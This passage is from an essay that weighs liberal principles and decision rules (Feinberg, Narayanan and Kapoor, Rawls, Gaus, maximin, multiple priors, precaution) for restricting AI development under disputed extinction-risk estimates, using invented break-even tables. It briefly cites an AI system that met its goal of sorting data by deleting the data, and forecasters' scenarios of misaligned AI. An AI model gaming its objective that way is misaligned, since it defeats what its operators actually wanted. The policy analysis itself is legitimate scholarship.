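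That conclusion doesn't take into account who is in danger. The man on the bridge risks only his own life, and Mill would let him cross because only he can judge whether his purpose is worth the risk. That reason would not apply to his passengers if he were driving a coach full of people who didn't know the bridge was unsafe. AI developers are more like the coach driver. They may sincerely believe that developing AI is worth the risk, but they can't accept that risk on behalf of eight billion other people.

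People cannot each decide for themselves whether to accept the risk from AI. Someone with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for faster medical research, while a healthy neighbour would refuse. Warning them would not let each of them choose, because either both face the risk or neither does. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and if the state does not restrict AI developers, they make that decision.

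### How likely a grave harm must be

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to clarify what Mill had left vague. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, point out that people sometimes mistake Mill's principle for a complete justification of coercion, when it states only one necessary condition. They quote Feinberg's more positive version, which holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if it would probably be effective in preventing harm to others and probably no other means would work as well at no greater cost to other values.

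Both parts of Feinberg's condition are difficult to establish for AI. A national cap might not be effective if developers in other countries carried on, and secure testing might work as well with less burden. But Feinberg requires only that both parts be probable.

Feinberg (1986), in *The moral limits of the criminal law*, argues that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a prohibition. It is also reasonable to accept more risk from useful conduct than from pointless conduct. This explains why states tolerate sober driving, which also kills people, but not drunk driving.

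If the state considered only the gravity of the harm, the rule would justify restricting AI on almost any estimate of the risk. Suppose a state may forbid an act that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person. If the required probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the state may also forbid an act that has a one in 80 trillion chance of killing all eight billion people. Even Thorstad's estimate is 16 million times higher than that. The rule would therefore be useless without its other half, which requires the state to count what people would lose from the restriction.

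Whether the rule supports a cap on AI development depends on whose estimate of the extinction risk it uses. Removing the whole risk would save 8,000 lives in expectation if the risk is one in a million, and 3 billion if it is 37%. A cap that lasted for several years could easily cause more than 8,000 deaths by delaying new medicines, but could hardly cause 3 billion. The rule therefore forbids the cap at one in a million and supports it at 37%, and participants in the same tournament defended both estimates.

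If we count future generations, extinction is even worse, and a probability of one in a million might be enough to justify the cap. But this would replace a dispute about probability with one about how much we owe people who do not yet exist.

Feinberg's rule does better with small disagreements. If one official thinks a drug will kill one patient in 1,000 and another thinks one in 2,000, they will usually reach the same decision. The rule also does better with cheap measures, though by less than one might hope. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a register that removed only a thousandth of the risk would save eight lives in expectation, and a state might well save more people by spending the money on ambulances.

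In an earlier essay, *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg requires only reasonable grounds to think that a law is necessary to prevent harm or an unreasonable risk of it. A legislator who has given the other side a fair hearing might meet that standard by relying on the AI experts' estimate of 3%. Another might just as reasonably rely on a figure of one in a million and vote against the same law.

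## Whether the state must justify its risk estimate to those who reject it

Two legislators can meet Feinberg's standard and still vote opposite ways. If the one worried about catastrophe wins, the state will use its power on people who have good grounds for rejecting the estimate behind the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state may not do this.

### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has roughly these steps:

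1. A state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting comparable past cases, by calculating it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.
3. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and nobody has a tested theory of it.
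4. Nobody can show whose judgement about it deserves trust.
5. Reasonable people can therefore reject any estimate, so the state may not restrict AI because of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show how a theory can justify a precise probability. Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Forecasters of AI risk have no such theory. In the explanations they wrote for the 2022 tournament, some imagined an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and kills everyone by accident, while others imagined one that looks for resources in space and leaves us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anybody else's.

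The fourth step is sound for now, because existing track records are far too short to show who is good at judging very rare events. The first step is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor support it by saying that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. But it is much easier to explain an estimate than to find one that nobody can reasonably reject. Carlsmith explained his 5% estimate in six steps, and Thorstad, after reading the explanation, gave one in five million. If the state only has to explain its estimate, it could use Carlsmith's. The conclusion follows only if the state must have the agreement of every reasonable person, or at least leave them no reasonable ground for refusing it.

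Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title suggests. They don't object to companies using these forecasts, and they think that when a policy is mild, such as preparing for economic disruption, it matters less whether the forecast satisfies every reasonable person. A review on the legal website Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

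### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show loyalty to the AI safety movement. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a note that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they don't discuss why, because the people who want to restrict freedom are relying on high estimates. They say a low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used it to justify a restriction.

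This position is consistent as long as they claim only that the case for restriction is unproven. But they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader replied, people who think nobody can estimate the risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it. A reasonable person can reject the claim that restriction would raise the risk as easily as they can reject a p(doom) of 3%.

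### From a rule to a scale

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the principle in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and remain under human control. They call a risk "speculative" if it might really be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative.

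The distinction is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't show that a state should wait for the results. If astronomers had given YR4 a 2% chance of hitting a city the following week, the government would have evacuated the city, even though the true risk might have been zero. Whether a state should wait depends on whether the answer will come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that it will, because they think evidence will probably never settle the differences of outlook between the two camps.

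They offer some evidence that people care about legitimacy. During the dispute over California's AI safety bill, they say, many of the scholars who opposed it did so mainly because they felt the government was exceeding its authority. This shows that the complaint is sincere, but people who wanted the bill's protection could feel just as sincerely that the state had abandoned them.

A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it is continuous with earlier technologies. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's own outlook is also a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They would presumably answer that nobody is using their outlook to restrict anyone. But they recommend that governments cautiously encourage openly released models, though they accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.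 Their principle lets a state expose people to a disputed danger but not use force to protect them from it, so it depends heavily on the difference between the two.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor took a more flexible position in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

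This is a considerable change, because a restriction based on a disputed forecast is no longer ruled out but needs a better justification. They also describe American export controls on chips as modest and say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line, whereas the 2024 argument treated reasonable disagreement as the objection to such restrictions.

The newer test is also less strict about some restrictions than Narayanan and Kapoor may intend. They have misuse in mind, where a terrorist does the harm and the company only made the tool. But if an AI system escapes control, the company that built it is directly responsible. A cap on the size of new systems, passed by a legislature after ordinary debate and aimed at loss of control, would have only one of the three features. It would still need a strong justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor fairly ask anyone who proposes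 such a cap where the restrictions would stop as AI improves.

### Rawls and Gaus on disputed facts

The principle that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on comes from a tradition that began with disagreements about religion and morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this tradition treats such disagreement as a normal result of human reasoning under fairly good conditions, not as a sign of prejudice or stupidity. John Rawls concluded that officials should defend at least the most important laws with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. On this view, a legislator may not ban divorce on the ground that God forbids it.

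Officials also need facts, and Rawls let them use common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", as Badano recounts in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*. That seems to exclude every estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor would wish. But it excludes low estimates as well as high ones, and any confident claim about what would be lost by restricting AI. The rule limits which facts officials may cite, but it doesn't require them to leave AI alone when they have none. To reach that conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the presumption in favour of freedom.

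Rawls's rule may not apply to most AI laws. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls applies it to fundamental political questions. A ban on publishing model weights might raise such a question, since it limits what people may publish, but a limit on chip exports probably wouldn't. Some of Rawls's followers extend the rule to all laws.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the science has to be uncontroversial. According to Badano, some require a wide consensus among the relevant scientists, some require one in society at large, and others have dropped the requirement. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out that Rawls never explained when science counts as controversial, and finds no good reason in his theory to privilege uncontroversial science.

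The pandemic shows how much a strict requirement would restrict what states can do. *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?* notes that states imposed lockdowns and mask mandates that severely limited people's liberties while experts disagreed and the evidence was changing quickly. If states had been required to wait for consensus, they could have done very little in the first months. Some people would welcome that result, but they would also have to accept it for a deadlier disease.

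Badano also drops the requirement because scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. In one well-known case, toxicologists studying dioxins had to decide whether borderline marks on slides of rat liver were signs of cancer. The slides could not settle the question, so the toxicologists had to consider whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger. Scientists with different values will therefore keep disagreeing even when they are all competent. Similarly, an AI researcher who mainly fears missing a real danger may require less evidence before calling a system dangerous than one who mainly fears raising a false alarm.

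In *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Badano and Matteo Bonotti defend a weaker test, under which a reason is public if other citizens can assess it by standards they share, whether or not it convinces them. Carlsmith's argument would pass because anyone can examine his six steps and say which one fails, but a famous scientist's estimate of "10%" with no argument behind it would not. This test seems right for AI because it keeps the most appealing part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that officials must not cite a number in place of reasons, without treating disagreement alone as grounds for ruling out a law.

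Gerald Gaus gives sceptics more grounds to object. On his view, each citizen must have sufficient reason to prefer a law to having no law on the matter, though citizens need not share the same reasons. A citizen who has better reason to prefer no law has what Gaus calls a defeater, and the law is then illegitimate. He counts only the reasons people would have after a fair amount of thought, so an objection that comes from ignorance doesn't defeat a law. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had studied the question at length, so this condition would not disqualify them.

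### Hickman's defence of the numbers

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor on the use of subjective probabilities. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. She first objects that people who avoid numbers use vague words instead, which others understand very differently. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say these should suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks what range they mean, and how much they think restrictions would raise the risk.

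People can also use numbers to find out why they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both then estimate the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first puts it at 1% and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The second puts it at 80% and would raise their extinction estimate only to 10.2%, because it already allowed for such attacks.

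The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means that today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure the sceptic gave. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "much more worried", so the slip rather supports Hickman's case for writing numbers down.

Hickman adds that forecasts can summarise confusing evidence. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, while a magazine article judged that it probably wouldn't. The forecast reached 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after another outlet flatly denied that Russia would invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind. Earlier wars had also started with troops gathering at a border,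 and the outcome was soon known.

Hickman's reply shows that officials will probably think more clearly with probabilities than without them, but not that a probability can justify coercion. A detective may work better by estimating the probability that each suspect is guilty, but a court could not convict anyone on the basis of that estimate. Hickman partly recognises this, since she thinks policymakers should care less about the exact spread of p(doom) estimates than about how much risk they will tolerate and which warning signs to look for.

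### People who never agreed to the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what the state owes to developers, while Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers developers' obligations to everybody else. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge but at least asks the passengers first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked hardly any of the people his products might endanger. Häggström therefore thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, which reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof.

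Many philosophers accept that people have a right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm, as Smith observes, but it is difficult to say what this right forbids. Someone who makes toast slightly increases the chance that a fire will kill the neighbours. If the right forbids this without the neighbours' consent, it also forbids many other ordinary activities. If it forbids only larger risks, we need to know how large a risk must be. Applying such a threshold to AI requires an estimate of the risk, which is what experts dispute. A developer who believes the risk is one in five million will say that training a model, like making toast, is too safe to require consent.

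The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered letting people take risks with others as long as they compensated anyone they harmed. He thought some risky acts could be forbidden instead, partly because people would otherwise live in fear. People disadvantaged by a ban, such as an epileptic forbidden to drive, would be owed compensation, but he saw no need to pay someone for giving up Russian roulette played on strangers. Compensation is useless after extinction, so Nozick's approach favours a ban if the risk is serious. It might also weaken the developers' complaint, because the state could pay them for what they lose. Whether it should pay them depends on whether building powerful AI is more like driving or more like Russian roulette, and the two sides disagree about that.

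Häggström also cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why medical consent is a poor model for large projects. If everyone could refuse a new technology the way a patient can refuse an operation, one person could stop it, and most of the progress that made societies rich would never have happened. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people cannot opt out.

Hansson himself suggests that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic is an example, because most people who face danger from cars also benefit from them. AI might qualify if its benefits reach nearly everyone. But at present a few companies impose the risk, and a farmer who never uses AI can't impose anything comparable on them in return. The objection to this arrangement has some force even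 if the risk is small, because it is about who decides whether to take the risk. It supports public oversight of the companies more than it supports a ban.

Some people would consent to a fairly large risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for AI's potential benefits, including protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

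### Whether leaving AI alone is coercion

A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the state needs to justify only what it does by force. On this view, the state must justify restricting a developer, because it enforces the restriction by threatening fines or prison, but it need not justify leaving the developer alone, since that threatens nobody.

A state that allows a risky training run also uses its power to protect it. If a frightened neighbour broke into a data centre to stop the run, the police would arrest them. The state protects the company's property, enforces its contracts, and forbids other people to defend themselves against what the company is doing. In return for giving up private force, citizens expect the state to protect them.

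On the other hand, laws against breaking into buildings have a justification that almost everyone accepts and that has nothing to do with AI. The neighbour can't make those laws illegitimate just by being afraid, or anyone could do the same by fearing a telephone mast. So leaving AI alone is not coercion in the way that a ban is, but the state still has to tell the neighbour why it thinks the danger is small enough to permit. That explanation will depend on an estimate as disputed as the one behind a ban.

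### What a veto would do

Requiring every informed person to agree gives each of them a veto. Thorstad, who doubts that the risk is high, could block restrictions on AI if they needed unanimous agreement, and Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, could block AI development if it did. The requirement therefore can't determine policy until we know what happens when people disagree, which is what the two sides dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor would let developers proceed, while Häggström would make them wait.

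Philosophers have discussed this problem for climate change. *Should liberal communities respect bad believers?* considers people who reject mainstream climate science but whom we can't simply call irrational. If their objections counted, the state could not act on some of the best-supported scientific findings. Kappel's *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021) discusses the same difficulty for evolution, vaccines and genetically modified crops. It starts from the common assumption that well-functioning scientific institutions should supply the facts when they are not obvious.

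A government can reasonably answer someone who rejects climate science by pointing to a discipline with tested methods, where the objector is free to challenge the findings. It can't give this answer to someone who doubts the danger from AI, because the doubters include prominent AI researchers and some of the world's most accurate forecasters, and no scientific institution has arrived at a figure for them to reject. Sceptics about AI risk therefore have a better claim to a veto than sceptics about climate change. But granting them one would also be more dangerous, because the lack of settled science that makes their doubts reasonable also means that no one can rule out that they are badly wrong.

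### Agreement that the risk is not negligible

People may not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe to agree on policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for what legal theorists call an incompletely theorised agreement on AI policy, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, *AI is not normal technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct but rejects their reasons. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal to prepare governments for very powerful AI, assumes only "a real possibility" that such AI will arrive within ten years. It argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern it now, because building that capacity will take years.

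The shared premise about extinction would be that the risk is not negligible. Most participants in the 2022 tournament would probably accept that. Three-quarters of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Many sceptics in the 2023 project probably would too, since they found their own estimates worrying.

Forecasters who put the risk at one in a million are a harder case. That is less than a third of the risk of dying from lightning in the Forecasting Research Institute's list for the public, and few people would call lightning a reason to change how they live. Such a forecaster might still call the risk "not negligible", because 8,000 expected deaths are a lot. But people could then agree on the phrase while meaning quite different things by it, as Hickman says of such words.

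Even sincere agreement would support only measures that the least worried person has reason to want. Suppose three people put the risk at one in a million, 0.4% and 25%, and the state is considering three laws. The death toll assigned to each law is invented. It counts people the state could have saved by using the same resources elsewhere, and people who would die because medicine was delayed.

| Law | Share of the risk removed | Cost in lives | Lives saved at one in a million | At 0.4% | At 25% |
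|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report accidents | 0.1% | 5 | 8 | 32,000 | 2 million |
| Companies need a licence for large models | 1% | 10,000 | 80 | 320,000 | 20 million |
| No model may exceed a certain size | 10% | 1 million | 800 | 3.2 million | 200 million |

All three people have reason to prefer compulsory reporting to no law. The first has reason to reject the licence and the cap, so on Gaus's view only the reporting law would be legitimate. A fourth person who put the risk at zero would have reason to reject the reporting law too, which would make it illegitimate as well. Agreement that there is some risk, without agreement on its probability, can therefore justify precautions that burden people little to nearly everyone, but it can't justify a cap to people who think the cap would kill far more people than it saved.

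Any state that imposes such a cap will have to do so over the objections of informed people, but it can offer them a fair procedure. It can publish the reasoning behind its estimate, let sceptics challenge each step, and leave the decision to elected representatives whom voters can remove. Häggström also wants democratic rather than individual consent, but he thinks this would require a well-informed electorate and elections fought largely over AI, and he sees neither at present. A national election would also exclude most of the people affected. Americans could vote on how much risk their companies may take, but people in other countries would face the same risk, and might lose the same medicines, without a vote.

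## Decision rules for when no single probability is agreed

A legislature willing to act over some citizens' objections still needs a way to choose a policy. Suppose a measure would do harm equivalent to 10 million deaths, mostly by delaying new medicines, and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. (These numbers are invented.) The usual rule is to choose the policy with the best expected value, which here means the fewest expected deaths.

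If the probability of extinction is *p*, the measure saves 0.1 × *p* × 8 billion lives in expectation. This equals the 10 million lives lost to the measure when *p* is 1.25%. Whether the measure is worth imposing therefore depends on whose estimate is used. It is worth imposing at the AI experts' 3%, which implies 24 million lives saved, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which implies 3 million.

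Officials need to know only whether the probability is above or below 1.25%. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests this kind of break-even analysis in *‘We simply do not know’* for cases where officials know only the range a probability falls in. The measure would pass if everyone put the risk between 2% and 30% and fail if everyone put it below 1%, but estimates for AI fall on both sides of 1.25%.

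People would also have to agree on how much AI is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) compares a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by, for example, 30% a year. If *W*₀ is total welfare without the AI and *W*₁ is total welfare if the AI turns out well, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting is 1 − *W*₀ ÷ *W*₁. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, this is about 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. It falls to 0.28% or 0.001% if welfare approaches a ceiling, because more wealth then adds little to the welfare that people who are already fairly rich would lose by dying.

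Growiec and Prettner prefer the versions with a ceiling, under which even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high a risk. But they compare building such AI immediately with never building it, and they warn that people's attitudes to ordinary consumption may not show how much extinction risk humanity would accept.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

If nobody can agree on a probability, one option is to use the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the sensible choice.

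Maximin provides no reason to impose our measure, because removing a tenth of the risk leaves extinction possible, so the worst outcome is the same with the measure as without it. The rule would favour only a policy that removed the danger completely, such as a worldwide ban that nobody could evade, and it would favour that policy almost regardless of the harm it did. Even if the ban killed 7 billion people and the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, the ban's worst outcome would still be better than the death of all 8 billion.

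In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) uses maximin to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. He imagines government scientists reporting that a new technology could do enormous harm, although they can't say precisely how likely this is. Only the most radical libertarian, he argues, would wait for a precise figure, and governments already regulate pandemics and genetic modification without one. He concludes that maximin supports AI regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

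The argument against waiting for precision is convincing, but maximin doesn't support the conclusion. Reducing a risk makes the worst outcome less likely but no less bad, so anyone who values the reduction is relying on at least a rough probability. Tokson does give one, saying that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents did so on only one of the four questions, the one about losing control of AI, and that majority was just 51%.

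Tokson also argues that such estimates have some basis in experience. AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks, and some systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that learned to sort data by deleting it. Humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. This evidence is relevant, but people can draw very different probabilities from it, as the reviewers of Carlsmith's six steps did.

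Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. His later essay takes from John Rawls three conditions that make the rule more reasonable: nobody has reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome. AI arguably meets the first condition and certainly meets the third, but it doesn't meet the second, because it might bring great gains in health and wealth. Sunstein adds that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything it had on preventing a few of them and have nothing left for harms that are nearly certain.

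Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for applying maximin. Sunstein remarks that the example now looks badly out of date, which should worry anyone confident that AI is a good case. Sunstein still thinks strong protection is reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent.

### Using several probabilities at once

A less extreme approach is to keep the whole range of estimates. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a puzzle about two urns, each containing 100 red or black balls. Urn A has 50 of each, but you don't know the mixture in urn B. You win $100 if the ball drawn from an urn is the colour you bet on. People tend to prefer betting on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability for urn B can explain this, because if the chance of drawing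 black is below 50%, the chance of drawing red must be above 50%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider several probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the least favourable. If you think anywhere from 30 to 70 of its balls are black, a bet on black is worth only $30 to you at worst, and so is a bet on red. A bet on either colour in urn A is worth $50. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must be choosing this way. One condition is that the person never dislikes hedging between two equally good bets.

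For our measure, suppose a government accepts both groups' estimates as possible:

| If the risk is | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 30 million | 37 million |
| 3% | 240 million | 226 million |

The worst figure is 240 million without the measure and 226 million with it, so the rule requires the government to impose the measure. In effect, the government uses the highest estimate it accepts. If it also accepted Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, it would have to impose a measure that caused nearly 800 million deaths to reduce the risk by a tenth.

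The rule can also forbid the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. If the government accepted as possible that the measure would raise the risk from 3% to 3.3%, the worst figure with the measure would be 274 million, and the rule would reject it. The result depends on which opinions the government admits, which the rule doesn't determine. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* partly answers this question by showing that, under certain conditions on respecting people's unanimous preferences, society should consider only weighted averages of its members' probabilities. This excludes probabilities higher or lower than any member's, but it doesn't show whether to include Yampolskiy's.

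Some philosophers reject the idea of holding several probabilities at once. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) describes two bets on the same event. In one you lose $10 if the event happens and win $15 if it doesn't, and in the other these payoffs are swapped. Taking both guarantees $5, but a person who judged each bet separately by its least favourable probability could refuse both. A government that considered its AI laws one at a time could make the same kind of mistake, but it could avoid this by considering them together.

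Another rule, minimax regret, favours the policy that could fall least far short of the best alternative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse it with maximin. If the government imposes our measure and the risk is really 0.38%, it loses 7 million more lives than it would have by doing nothing. If it does nothing and the risk is really 3%, it loses 14 million more than it would have with the measure. Minimax regret therefore favours the measure. If the higher estimate were 2%, it would favour doing nothing, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would still favour the measure.

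Both rules give an extreme estimate full weight as soon as the government accepts it as possible. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each possibility a "degree of membership" between zero and one. Unlike probabilities, these numbers needn't add up to one. Suppose the possible risks are one in a million, with full membership, and 25%, with a membership of 0.05. If the risk is one in a million, imposing the measure could cause about 10 million unnecessary deaths. If it is 25%, failing to impose the measure could cause 190 million. Multiplied by 0.05, the second figure becomes 9.5 million, which is less than 10 million, so the government should do nothing. With a membership of 0.1, it becomes 19 million, and the government should act.

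This lets officials doubt an estimate without excluding it, but they then have to justify the 0.05. They also can't appeal to a rule that experts agree is best. In an earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski advise discarding any policy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining policies, but no best way. This test doesn't rule out either imposing our measure or doing nothing, because each is better than the other for some value of the risk.

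### Precaution on both sides

Many governments and treaties appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of the weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this. But the weak version does little to settle the dispute over our measure, which is cost-effective only if the risk is above 1.25%.

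The strong version of the precautionary principle requires precautions against any plausible threat to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the precautions are expensive. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, written by a group of environmentalists, added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity. An AI company would then have to show that its next model was safe, which may be impossible if nobody can agree on how to estimate the danger.

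Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids regulation too. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and slow approval of new drugs protects some patients while others die waiting. The expense of regulation can also kill, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. One study he cites estimated one death for every $15 million spent. At that rate, our measure would cause 10 million deaths, so the strong version forbids both imposing it and leaving AI alone. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle (2003)* calls the principle "literally paralyzing" for this reason.

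Supporters of precaution can escape the paralysis by limiting the principle to catastrophes. Delaying a medicine may kill millions, but humanity would recover. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies such a principle, which Sunstein calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and concludes that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. This works as long as only one option risks catastrophe. If restricting AI might also cause extinction, for example by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, the principle again forbids both options, and officials have to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

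### When a small risk deserves attention

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) defends a more modest version of Feinberg's rule: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He thinks the editors needed to be extremely confident that the danger was negligible to give this advice, and that they lacked the expertise to justify such confidence.

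Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches, so people who knew the shuttle well differed by a factor of 1,000. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. That is a good reason to listen to alarmed experts, although people rarely discuss the launches where alarmed experts turned out to be wrong.

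Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Even David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is twice that limit. By this standard, nearly everyone who has given a figure above zero should agree that AI deserves attention. But this compares the risk of a single flight with the risk of decades of AI development. With 100,000 flights a day, the world accepts about three serious accidents a year.

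A low bar for attention also doesn't justify every restriction. Our measure breaks even at a risk 125,000 times higher than Price's benchmark. Price cites two ways of handling mistakes. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Funding research into a danger is like admitting a patient for tests. Forbidding someone to build a model is more like a conviction, although acquitting a guilty person doesn't put everybody's life at risk.

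Critics often compare arguments from very small risks to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor make the comparison in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if extinction is almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then preventing it must always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

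The charge is fair against some arguments. If we count a trillion future people, the break-even probability for our measure falls from 1.25% to 0.01%. If we count ten thousand trillion, it falls to one in 100 million, and almost any estimate would justify the measure. The same reasoning can support the opposite policy, since there is some tiny chance that AI will save all those people from another disaster.

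But the charge doesn't apply to the original calculation, which counts only people alive today and needs a risk of more than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly observe that even a 1% risk to billions of people would imply drastic policies, but this isn't a flaw in the arithmetic. Their real objection is that nobody has shown the risk to be that high.

### Policies that suit the whole range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The table applies the break-even calculation to five kinds of policy. The shares and costs are invented, but the order of the policies is probably right.

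| Policy | Share of the risk removed | Cost in lives | Lowest risk that justifies it | How easily the state can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose accidents | 0.1% | 5 | 1 in 1.6 million | Easily |
| Companies report large training runs and safety tests | 0.2% | 50 | 1 in 320,000 | Easily, though it can't make leaked secrets private again |
| Companies pay for harm their AI causes | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 | Easily for future harm |
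| Large models need a licence | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Fairly easily, but delays have already cost something |
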